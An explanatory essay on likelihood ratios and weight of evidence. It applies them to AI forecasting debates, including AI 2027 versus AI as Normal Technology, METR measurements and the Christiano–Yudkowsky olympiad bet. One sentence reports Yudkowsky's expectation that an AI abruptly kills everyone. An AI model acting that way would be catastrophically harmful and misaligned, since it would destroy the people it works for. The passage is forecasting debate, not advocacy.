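# Likelihood ratios as a measure of an AI indicator's diagnostic value

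## What does a likelihood ratio measure?

A likelihood ratio measures how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. If an observation has a probability of 60% under the first hypothesis and 15% under the second, the ratio is 4, and the observation favours the first. Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret diagnostic tests, and British codebreakers used them in the Second World War to work out the settings of German cipher machines. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts about artificial intelligence, where people use benchmark scores, company revenues, accidents and the pace of research as evidence about which future is coming.

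A *scenario* is one of several competing hypotheses about how AI might develop. An *indicator* is something people watch for evidence about which scenario is true. Its *reading* is the value or outcome it takes, such as a score, a date, or whether an event happened. The *likelihood* of a reading is its probability if a given scenario is true. In this technical sense, "likelihood" never means the probability of a scenario given a reading, though in ordinary English the word is nearly a synonym for "probability".

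The following example is invented, including its numbers. In the automation scenario, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research within three years, and progress accelerates. In the steady scenario, people continue to do the essential work, and progress stays at its present pace. The indicator is the time a leading laboratory needs to finish a fixed set of research projects, which an outside auditor measures every year. This year, the projects took less than half as long as last year. A forecaster judges that the probability of such a reading is 60% if the automation scenario is true and 15% if the steady scenario is true, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, because each assumes a different scenario.

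### Prior odds and posterior odds

The probability of the automation scenario depends on both the ratio of 4 and the *prior odds*, the odds between the two scenarios before the reading comes in. Suppose the forecaster had given automation 10% and steady progress 90%, making the prior odds 1 to 9. In 1,000 imaginary futures split in those proportions, the reading appears in 60 of the 100 automation futures and 135 of the 900 steady-progress futures. Since the reading has arrived, only those 195 futures remain possible. The *posterior odds* are therefore 60 to 135, or 4 to 9, which gives the automation scenario a probability of about 31%.

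Alan Turing explained the rule to newcomers by counting cases in just this way, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), the typeset edition of a paper he wrote during the war. The algebra is short. Write A for the automation scenario, S for the steady one and R for the reading, with a vertical bar for "given". The probability that A is true and R occurs is P(A) × P(R | A), and it is also P(R) × P(A | R). The same two expressions hold for S. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for S cancels P(R) and leaves

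P(A | R) / P(S | R) = [P(A) / P(S)] × [P(R | A) / P(R | S)]

or, in words,

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.**

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. The statistician I. J. Good derives it in much the same way in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* and calls it mathematically trivial but interesting. Because P(R) cancels, nobody has to estimate how probable the reading was overall, only how probable it was under each scenario.

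People who apply the same likelihood ratio reach different probabilities if they started from different ones. With the illustrative ratio of 4, someone who began at 1% for the automation scenario ends at about 4%, someone who began at 50% ends at 80%, and someone who began at 90% ends at about 97%. Two forecasters who agree about the likelihoods can therefore still disagree about the scenario after reading the same audit. If one started at 10% and the other at 50%, the gap between them widens from 40 percentage points to about 49, although the second forecaster's odds remain nine times the first's.

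In *Weight of Evidence*, Good argues against measuring evidence by how many percentage points it moves a forecast. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are both 25 points, but the first needs a likelihood ratio of only 3, while the second needs conclusive evidence. A 25-point rise from 0.9 would give 1.15, which is not a probability. The likelihood ratio does not depend on where the forecaster started.

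A likelihood ratio measures the relative size of two likelihoods, not their absolute size. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* gives an example of oysters from two bays. In both bays, 11% of the oysters hold pearls. In the first bay, 4% of the oysters with pearls are blue, compared with 8% of the empty ones. In the second bay, 13% of the oysters with pearls are blue, compared with 26% of the empty ones. Blue oysters are much more common in the second bay, but in both bays an oyster with a pearl is half as likely to be blue as an empty one. So the chance that a blue oyster holds a pearl is the same in both, about 6%.

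### Two probabilities that people confuse

In the laboratory example, the probability of the reading given the automation scenario is 60%, while the probability of the automation scenario given the reading is 31%. The second probability also depends on the prior odds and on how probable the reading is under the steady scenario. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one to make, to conclude that the automation scenario is probably true because it made the reading probable.

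Medical screening shows how large the error can be. Arbital describes an HIV test that comes out positive for 99.7% of infected people and 0.2% of uninfected people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 500. But among blood donors of whom only 1 in 100,000 has the virus, a donor who tests positive has only about a 0.5% chance of being infected. Someone who mistook the probability of a positive result given infection for the probability of infection given a positive result would tell the donor that the chance was 99.7%. Arbital attributes the figures to a study of Chinese donors that it does not cite, so they are best taken as an example of the arithmetic.

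The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* distinguishes three questions, taken from the statistician Richard Royall, that one may ask after a positive test: whether the result is evidence of disease, how strongly to believe that the patient has it, and whether to treat. The likelihood ratio measures only the evidence. Deciding how strongly to believe also requires prior odds, and deciding whether to treat requires a view of the costs and benefits. Likewise, in the AI example, the reading favours the automation scenario four to one, but that scenario is still not probable.

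A likelihood ratio can also favour the wrong hypothesis when nobody has made a mistake. If the steady scenario is true, the laboratory's times will still halve in 15% of cases, and a careful forecaster will then move towards automation. Good shows that when a hypothesis is true, the chance of a reading that favours the alternative by a factor of *k* or more is at most 1 in *k*. That chance is at most 25% for a factor of 4 or more, and at most 1% for a factor of 100 or more.

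### Weight of evidence

Multiplication is awkward when there are many readings, and people have poor intuitions about it. Taking logarithms turns the rule into addition. The *weight of evidence* of a reading is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and adding it to the log prior odds gives the log posterior odds. In base 2 the unit is the *bit*, and one bit doubles the odds. In base 10 the unit is the *ban*, which multiplies the odds by ten. A *deciban* is a tenth of a ban, and a bit is about 3.01 decibans.

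| Likelihood ratio | Bits | Decibans | Probability after starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −2 | −6.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5/4 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.0 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 10 | 91% |
| 32 | 5 | 15.1 | 97% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 20 | 99% |

A negative weight favours the other hypothesis. The row for 32 corresponds to five separate readings that each double the odds. Starting from 50%, they raise the probability to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. The increases get smaller, although each reading is worth exactly one bit.

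In Turing's own example, the hypothesis is that a certain man died of heart failure. One man in five does, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The man died in his bed, which is true of 2/3 of men who die of heart failure and 1/4 of other men, so the likelihood ratio is 8/3. His father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6, a ratio of 12/5), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against 1/20, a ratio of 10). Turing scores these facts at 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, subtracts 6 for the prior odds, and gets about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. He remarks that the facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". In bits, the total is exactly 4, because the three ratios multiply to 64, which is 6 bits, and the prior odds are −2 bits. Adding the scores is valid only if the facts are conditionally independent, meaning that within each hypothesis, knowing one of them does not change the probability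 of the others.

I. J. Good thought that a deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. He offers this as an analogy with the decibel and reports no experiment, but it seems a sensible warning against scoring AI indicators too finely, since the likelihoods under each scenario are themselves judgements. Arguing over whether a reading has a likelihood ratio of 4 or 4.2 would be a waste of time.

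Weight of evidence in this sense can be positive or negative, so three bits for the automation scenario and three bits against it sum to zero, the same score as having no evidence. John Maynard Keynes used "weight" to mean the total amount of evidence, whichever way it points. Good disliked Keynes's notion and compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed, though he allowed that anyone who wanted it could add up the absolute values. The distinction is worth keeping because a forecaster at even odds after twenty conflicting readings is in a different position from one at even odds after none, even though their net scores are the same.

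The idea is much older than its units. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. Charles Sanders Peirce added the logarithm and the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878. He reasoned that two independent arguments should together produce a belief equal to the sum of the beliefs each would produce alone. Since the odds multiply, only their logarithm adds this way. In Good's view, Peirce had a special case of the modern concept and did not put it in Bayesian terms. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the general formula in 1921.

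Turing arrived at the idea around 1940 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) recounts that the German navy chose the three wheels of its Enigma machine from a set of eight. This gave 336 possible orders, too many for the available codebreaking machines to test. Turing devised a paper method, Banburismus, that identified the right-hand wheel by adding up small scores for and against each possibility, and this could cut the number of orders to 42. The "ban" is named after the town of Banbury, where the stationery came from. Good joined as Turing's statistical assistant in May 1941 and published on the ideas for much of his later career, starting with a book in 1950. He could not mention their origin, and did not speak publicly about having worked at Bletchley until 1976.

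Sources disagree about how much credit Turing deserves. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, credits him with the word "factor" for the multiplier of the odds and with being the first to see the value of naming the units, but concedes that Jeffreys already knew the theorem. In *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers argues that Turing did not invent the Bayes factor, which generalises the likelihood ratio to hypotheses that cover many possibilities by averaging the likelihood over them. He argues that Turing compared only simple hypotheses, with no averaging, and that Haldane and Jeffreys had published before him. The argument from dates is decisive. The other is less secure, since Good reports that the wartime work sometimes required a weighted average of factors and that Turing had noticed a special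 case of the theorem. Turing's independent contribution was to make the ratio a practical tool, with units that a roomful of people could add up.

### A ratio compares two named scenarios

How strongly a reading supports the automation scenario depends on which alternative the scenario is compared with. Good's notation makes this explicit by expressing the weight of evidence in favour of one hypothesis *as compared with* another. The alternative is easy to forget when there are only two scenarios.

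The laboratory example can be extended with a third scenario, again using illustrative numbers. In the spending scenario, research speeds up because laboratories buy far more computing power and hire many more people, while AI systems contribute little. The probability that project times halve is 60%, the same as in the automation scenario. The reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 for automation over steady progress, 4 for spending over steady progress, and 1 for automation over spending. If the prior probabilities were 10% for automation, 30% for spending and 60% for steady progress, the posterior probabilities are about 18%, 55% and 27%. Automation has nearly doubled in probability, but spending is still three times as probable as automation, as it was before the audit. The reading doesn't help determine whether AI systems or money sped up the research.

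A single ratio can replace the pairs by comparing the automation scenario with "not automation", but it then depends on the priors of the other two scenarios. The likelihood of the reading under "not automation" is the average of its likelihoods under spending and steady progress, weighted by how probable each scenario is. With the priors above, that average is 30% and the ratio is 2. If the priors of the other two scenarios are exchanged, so that spending has 60% and steady progress 30%, the ratio falls to 1.33, even though the likelihood under each scenario is unchanged. Ratios between named scenarios do not depend on these priors, so two forecasters can share them without first agreeing on how probable the scenarios are.

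A harder limit comes from scenarios that nobody has listed. Turing met it in a cipher problem where three intercepted messages all had V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guessed that the chance of a cipher having such a rule was about 1 in 5 million. If the letters were random, the chance of all three messages having that pair was 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 28 bits, enough to outweigh the prior and leave odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. Turing then called his own argument "to some extent fallacious", because it allowed for only two possibilities. The pair might be fixed for that day only, the cipher might permit four pairs, with the same one chosen three times by chance, or VG might encipher a common pair such as TH. He wrote that it was always necessary to remember that there might be "other theories not yet suggested".

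I'm inclined to say the problem is worse for AI than for ciphers. Ciphers were hard enough, but their designers at least built them to a definite rule.

A list of AI scenarios may omit the true one. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a forecaster gives automation 45%, steady progress 50% and "something else" 5%. The forecaster then sees a reading that had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under automation, 1 in 100,000 under steady progress and 1 in 5 under "something else". The likelihood ratio of automation to steady progress is 100, so the odds between them rise from 0.9 to 90. But the probability of automation falls from 45% to about 4%, because nearly all the probability shifts to "something else". A forecaster who had left out that 5% would have ended up almost certain of automation.

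Nobody can calculate the likelihood of a reading under a scenario that nobody has described, so the 1 in 5 is made up. But a forecaster can look at the likelihoods themselves as well as their ratio. If every listed scenario makes the reading much less probable than some plausible alternative might, the list probably needs another scenario.

### Readings, indicators and importance

Each possible reading of an indicator has its own likelihood ratio. In the original two-scenario example, project times that halve favour automation by 4 to 1. Times that do not halve have a probability of 40% under automation and 85% under steady progress, so they favour steady progress by about 2 to 1. The *diagnostic value* of an indicator is how well it separates the scenarios on average over its possible readings, and it can be low even when one reading has a very large ratio. For example, an event might have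 a probability of 1% under automation and 0.01% under steady progress (illustrative figures). If it happens, the ratio is 100. But under either scenario it will almost certainly not happen, and its absence has a ratio of 0.99, which barely changes the odds. Turing calculated an average of this kind, the expected weight of evidence, to judge Banburismus in advance.

An event's practical importance is also separate from its likelihood ratio. An accident with an AI system may injure people, change the law and deserve wide attention, yet be equally probable under the automation and steady scenarios, in which case its likelihood ratio between them is 1. The audited project times hurt nobody and would attract little attention, but they provide two bits of evidence. Good held that weight of evidence can stand in for usefulness only up to a point, and that a decision has to combine the final odds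 with the value of the outcomes. A government might reasonably spend more on preventing the accident than on the audit, and still learn more from the audit about which scenario it is in.

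## Why does a reading that every scenario predicts change nothing?

A reading that every scenario predicts has the same likelihood under all of them, and equal likelihoods cancel. If a reading R has probability *p* under scenario A and also under scenario B, then

posterior odds = prior odds × (*p* / *p*) = prior odds.

If every scenario gives a reading the same probability *p*, the reading doesn't change the probability of any scenario. This is true whether *p* is 0.95 and the reading was expected, or 0.001 and it was a surprise. It is also true for any number of scenarios. The posterior probability of scenario A is P(A) × *p*, divided by the sum of every scenario's prior probability times *p*. The prior probabilities add up to 1, so that sum is *p*, and the posterior probability equals P(A).

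A reading that fits a scenario is therefore not evidence for it by itself. A forecaster who points out that events are going just as her scenario predicted has given only one of the two likelihoods the ratio needs. A surprising reading is not evidence by itself either. If the head of a leading laboratory resigns on the day of a product launch, and that had a 1 in 1,000 chance under both scenarios (an illustrative figure), the odds between them don't change.

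A reading rarely has exactly the same probability under every scenario. But the more probable it is under one scenario, the less it can favour another. If the reading has a probability of 90% under B, the likelihood ratio in favour of A cannot exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, even if the reading is certain under A.

### When an expected reading fails to arrive

Suppose a reading has a probability of 0.98 under A and 0.90 under B (illustrative figures). If it occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or 1.09, which is 0.12 bits of evidence for A. If it does not occur, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.10, or 5 to 1 in favour of B, which is 2.32 bits. It would take nineteen conditionally independent occurrences of this kind to offset one absence.

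A forecaster who starts at 50% for A moves to 52.1% if the reading arrives and to 16.7% if it does not. Before looking, she should expect it with a probability of 94%, the average of 0.98 and 0.90. The average of her two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each is, comes to 0.94 × 52.1% + 0.06 × 16.7% = 50%, exactly where she began. The small gain is likely, the large loss is unlikely, and they balance. This is *conservation of expected evidence*, and it holds for any reading:

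P(A) = P(R) × P(A | R) + P(not R) × P(A | not R).

If observing a reading would raise the probability of A, not observing it must lower that probability. Someone who treats a new benchmark record as a sign of runaway progress, and a year without records as a sign that laboratories are hiding their best models, breaks this rule unless other likelihoods justify one of those updates. A forecaster who expects, on balance, to be more confident in A next year should be more confident now.

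The balance holds for probabilities but not for bits. If A is true, the expected weight of evidence in this example is 0.98 × 0.12 − 0.02 × 2.32, or about 0.07 bits in A's favour, so on average evidence still points towards the truth.

Absences are easy to miss because newspapers seldom report that something did not happen. An absence also needs a deadline to be informative, so "AI systems have not yet passed this test" means little until someone has stated the date by which each scenario predicts they will pass it.

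### Two groups in search of a disagreement

The best-documented example of this problem in AI forecasting comes from two groups with very different long-term views. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then AI research during 2027, and become superintelligent within about a year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were later. Twelve days after it was published, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually.

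In July 2025, Thomas Larsen from the AI 2027 group, Kapoor, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. That November, the three of them, with Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, described how much they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

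All of them expected most existing benchmarks to *saturate* within a few years, meaning that AI systems would match or beat human experts on every task in them. They thought every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 could be saturated by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised, either, if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A forecaster who counts benchmark records as evidence for one side and failed bookings as evidence for the other is therefore relying on results that both sides allowed for.

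However, one author may have meant 30% by "possible" and another 80%, in which case the saturation of every listed benchmark by 2028 would have a likelihood ratio well away from 1. The essay supports near-equal likelihoods for most benchmarks over the next few years, but does not establish them for all benchmarks by a fixed date.

The two groups disagreed about what saturation means. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. A system could resolve the software problems in SWE-Bench better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they consider some research benchmarks important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

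The AI 2027 and normal-technology views disagree about what happens after a benchmark saturates. Suppose, for illustration, that both views give a benchmark a 90% chance of saturating by the end of 2028. Given saturation, the chance that AI systems automate the corresponding job within two years is 50% on the AI 2027 view and 5% on the normal-technology view. Saturation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, while automation of the job within two years of saturation has a ratio of 10. Tracking whether the job is automated would therefore help distinguish the two views, but watching the benchmark more closely would not.

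Saturation may still help distinguish between forecasts within one camp. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's median year for strong AGI (AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do) was 2030, and Lifland's was 2035. Research benchmarks saturating early could reasonably favour 2030 over 2035 without favouring either man's view over Narayanan's.

### What the benchmark results of 2026 rule out

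By 2026 there were several such readings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, at which AI systems fail half the time. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview with Lifland released in August 2026, the host Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when they recorded it, put that length at about 14 hours. Lifland recalled it being something like 2 hours a year earlier. Filan added that METR's set of tasks was getting close to saturated.

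Both groups had expected results like these, so the results barely change the odds between their views. They do make a third view much less likely, that AI systems would stall at about their 2025 level. The table uses illustrative likelihoods and priors for the reading "AI systems come close to saturating a leading set of tasks in 2026".

| View | Likelihood | Prior | If they do | If they do not |
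|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 90% | 40% | 51% | 14% |
| Normal technology | 85% | 40% | 48% | 21% |
| Plateau | 5% | 20% | 1% | 66% |

The reading favours the AI 2027 view over the plateau by 18 to 1, but over normal technology by only 1.06 to 1. AI 2027 rises from 40% to 51% and normal technology from 40% to 48%, with all of the gain coming from the plateau. Each camp could truthfully say that the year's results had made its view more probable, but their disagreement would be almost unchanged.

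The plateau scenario and the normal-technology view are different positions, though people who hold either tend to be sceptical of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned against merging them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after the launch of GPT-5. They wrote in a section heading that readers whom disappointment with GPT-5 had nudged towards the normal-technology thesis possibly didn't quite understand it. By the same reasoning, a string of impressive models doesn't refute the thesis.

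In 2026 Steve Newman wrote in his newsletter Second Thoughts that the explosive view and the more cautious one "do not diverge in their predictions" until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected in the comments that, taken literally, this would mean there is no evidence until then. He expects plenty of evidence for one view or the other before strong AGI, but thinks people will have to interpret it carefully and run informative experiments to get more. He worries that people won't update without obvious, conclusive evidence. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and added "much" after "diverge".

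That one word matters because if the views never diverged, every ratio would be exactly 1, and no number of readings would separate them. If they diverge even a little, the small weights add up. For example, ten conditionally independent readings that each favour one view by 5 to 4 would together favour it by more than 9 to 1. Lifland is right that such evidence can exist, but Newman's original sentence fairly describes most of the evidence that people cite.

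Kapoor and his co-authors on the essay had promised to keep developing metrics that would distinguish their two futures, but they do not appear to have published any together by mid-November 2026. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which Kapoor wrote in 2026 with Peter Kirgis and 16 others, introduces a related project called CRUX, a programme of long and messy real-world tests. None of the listed authors is from the AI 2027 group. The paper argues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI systems do in use, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade automatically. In the first CRUX experiment, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store with two errors, one of which needed a human to step in.

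Tests like this come closer to measuring the disputed gap between scores and usefulness. But both groups would again have expected the agent to mostly succeed and make a couple of mistakes. The result could favor one group's view only if the groups had given different probabilities for the number of errors or the amount of human help.

### Curves that fit the same past

Growth curves raise the same difficulty when the evidence is a series of past measurements. *AI 2027* based its forecast of when AI systems would code better than humans partly on METR's measurements. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles at regular intervals, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The remaining 10% went to growth slower than exponential.

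In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*, all the doublings together take *T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + ... = 10*T*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite task length after 45 months, no matter how short the tasks were at the start.

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the forecast after going through its code. To show how little could be settled from the data, he fitted two accelerating curves to just 11 METR measurements. Each curve had three adjustable parameters, and the two fit almost equally well. By 2030, the task length became infinite on one curve but reached only a few months on the other. Measurements that fit both curves equally well have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them, however good the fit looks on a graph. They still count against curves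 that fit badly, and the critic argued that the forecast's own central curves fit badly.

The table shows how slowly such curves separate. Both curves start from the forecast's values of 15 minutes and 4.5 months, leaving out its separate allowance for AI speeding up research. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a measurement that falls exactly on the faster curve, assuming for illustration that the measurement error has a standard deviation of one doubling.

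| Months from start | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter | Likelihood ratio for the faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 minutes | 38 minutes | 1.0 |
| 12 | 95 minutes | 115 minutes | 1.04 |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours | 1.4 |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours | 6 |
| 30 | 25 hours | 344 hours | about 1,200 |

Even if every new measurement in the first year fell on the faster curve, a forecaster would learn almost nothing from them. After two and a half years, a single measurement would be nearly decisive, if METR still had tasks long enough to make it.

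Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several mistakes. He agreed that a graph the group had publicised did not represent the model's typical output, dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth, and awarded the critic $500. But he stood by the main conclusion. An updated version of the model still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and he thought the critic's alternative curve was less plausible than his own. He also defended using judgement where data were lacking, arguing that nobody could forecast AGI by extrapolation alone.

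A year later he told Filan that setting the shape of the curve is one of the biggest limitations of the method. By then his confidence in superexponential growth had risen to about 90%. It rests mainly on the argument that AI systems should eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, so the measured length must at some point become infinite. He gives some weight to how well the curve fits the past data, but says that his belief is not very sensitive to them, so a reader who is impressed by the fit is relying on evidence that he mostly does not rely on. His position is consistent, because data that fit two curves equally well do not change the odds between them.

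### Reading the date, the rate or the size

When every scenario predicts an indicator, a more specific question about it can often still distinguish between them. For example, two views may agree that something will happen but disagree about when. Suppose both give a benchmark a 95% chance of saturating by the end of 2029, but one gives it a 60% chance of saturating by the end of 2026 and the other gives it 20% (illustrative figures). Saturation by the end of 2029 has a likelihood ratio of 1. Saturation by the end of 2026 favors the first view by a ratio of 3, and saturation from 2027 to 2029 favors the second by a ratio of about 2.

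The joint essay contains a real example. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think AI systems will overcome the unreliability that makes them bungle a flight booking, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. A failed booking in 2027 would be very weak evidence for one view over the other, since both predict such failures then, but the year in which they become rare could be strong evidence.

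Rates can work in the same way. In February 2026 the AI 2027 group compared events with their scenario and found that progress was running at about two-thirds of the expected pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). They moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. A tally of fulfilled predictions would not have shown the shortfall. The slower pace is evidence against *AI 2027* only relative to a view that made this pace more probable.

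In November, METR published a more striking rate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Nearly everyone had expected Anthropic's models to keep improving. METR's researchers estimated that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported.

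Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They updated by discarding the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate, which is the same counting of cases as in Turing's explanation of Bayes' rule. In the median remaining future, AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers arrive in February 2027. They moved towards earlier dates because futures with early automation matched METR's estimate more often, a direction they could not have worked out from the low probability alone.

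The size of such an update depends on the question. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderate evidence that automation would then set off an intelligence explosion. A rate of progress also has to be compared with a baseline, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee summarises the reply of some sceptics that spending on computing power was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities, which would make spending the cause, as in the earlier scenario. METR's researchers said they were confident that faster growth in training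 compute was not the explanation, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check.

Other disputes are about the size of an effect. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that even if AI systems could do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs, he would expect no sudden break, because people would still do the work between the tasks. Full task automation would therefore fit his view as well as it fits Kokotajlo's, and telling the two apart would require measuring how much faster the whole process becomes afterwards. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. News that AI has helped to build another AI therefore shouldn't change his view, but evidence that the feedback is several times stronger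 than he estimates should.

Revenue is a simpler candidate. In the exchange under Newman's essay, Kokotajlo and Lifland pointed out that the revenue of leading AI companies had overtaken the figures in *AI 2027*, which they took as a sign that businesses were putting the technology to use quickly. Newman put the combined annual rate for OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion. He thought this was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied, which suggested to him that businesses were finding AI hard to integrate. Both interpretations are reasonable, but both were made after the figures were known. To get a likelihood ratio from the $60 billion, someone would have had to write down in advance how probable revenue of that size was if AI is a normal technology.

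## What did the 2025 olympiad gold medals settle between two rival forecasters?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both study the dangers of advanced AI, but they disagree about how suddenly it will transform the world. In late 2021 they looked for a near-term question that would separate their views, and chose whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school students, by 2025. They wrote down their probabilities in advance, 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. A few months later, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the terms and said how he would change his mind if he lost.

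### Two views of takeoff

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI that transforms the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about its speed in an online chat that they later published. Christiano expects it to be gradual. He defines takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That system would already be very valuable, so companies would build it as soon as they could, and economic growth would speed up well before the incredibly powerful AI arrived.

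Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. He denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10% of the human impact on the planet. Similarly, no one was running a cryptocurrency with a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. He also expects regulators to keep half-capable AI out of most of the economy, so its effects would barely show in the growth figures.

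These views hardly differ until the last few years before superintelligence. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Yudkowsky named some events he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, such as a four-year doubling of the economy or a single AI model that cost $10 trillion to train, but a forecaster might have to wait decades to see them.

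Christiano and Yudkowsky would at least know by 2025 whether an AI had won olympiad gold. Christiano expected automated theorem proving to improve along fairly straight lines as companies spent more on it. Yudkowsky thought the existing algorithms looked odd, as if the field were missing one idea, and said he would not be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold in 2024. A sudden leap in a neglected field fits his view of how technology advances. However, neither man's theory of takeoff implies a particular probability that an AI would win gold in a maths contest.

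### Fixing the terms

When a participant in the discussion pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave about an 8% chance that AI would meet the olympiad challenge by 2025, Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%. He later said he had seen a forecast that looked wrong and doubled it. He then noticed that the challenge required the developers to publish the system as open source before the contest. He dropped that condition because it concerned a company's willingness to publish rather than what AI could do.

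Christiano's forecast changed more. He first gave a win in 2024 a probability of around 1%, and soon afterwards gave a win by the end of 2025 under 4%. Then he went through ten past olympiads, asked which of them a very strong theorem prover might have won, and found that he had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold. His final forecasts were 8% for a gold and 4% for solving the hardest problem. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

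A gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 would count, as long as the developers had built the system before the contest and kept to the time limits. Silver and bronze would not count for either man. Christiano thought them much more likely than gold, perhaps 20%, and Yudkowsky had given no figure for them.

### One bit or an eighth of a bit

If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit. If none did, it would be 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.095 in Christiano's favour, or 0.13 bits, which Christiano rounded to an eighth of a bit. An observer who started at even odds would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold, but only to 52% for Christiano after four contests without one.

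The scores are lopsided because both men expected no gold. If Yudkowsky's 16% is taken at face value, he thought he was more than five times as likely to "lose" as to win. If the two had made eight separate forecasts at these odds and only one of the events had happened, Yudkowsky would have gained one bit from that event and lost 0.92 bits on the other seven, leaving him only 0.08 bits ahead.

The table shows how the stakes change with the probabilities. Christiano's 4% is the upper limit he gave before checking the past papers, and the 32% is illustrative.

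| Christiano | Yudkowsky | If an AI wins gold | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 2 bits to Yudkowsky | 0.19 bits to Christiano |
| 8% | 16% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 0.13 bits to Christiano |
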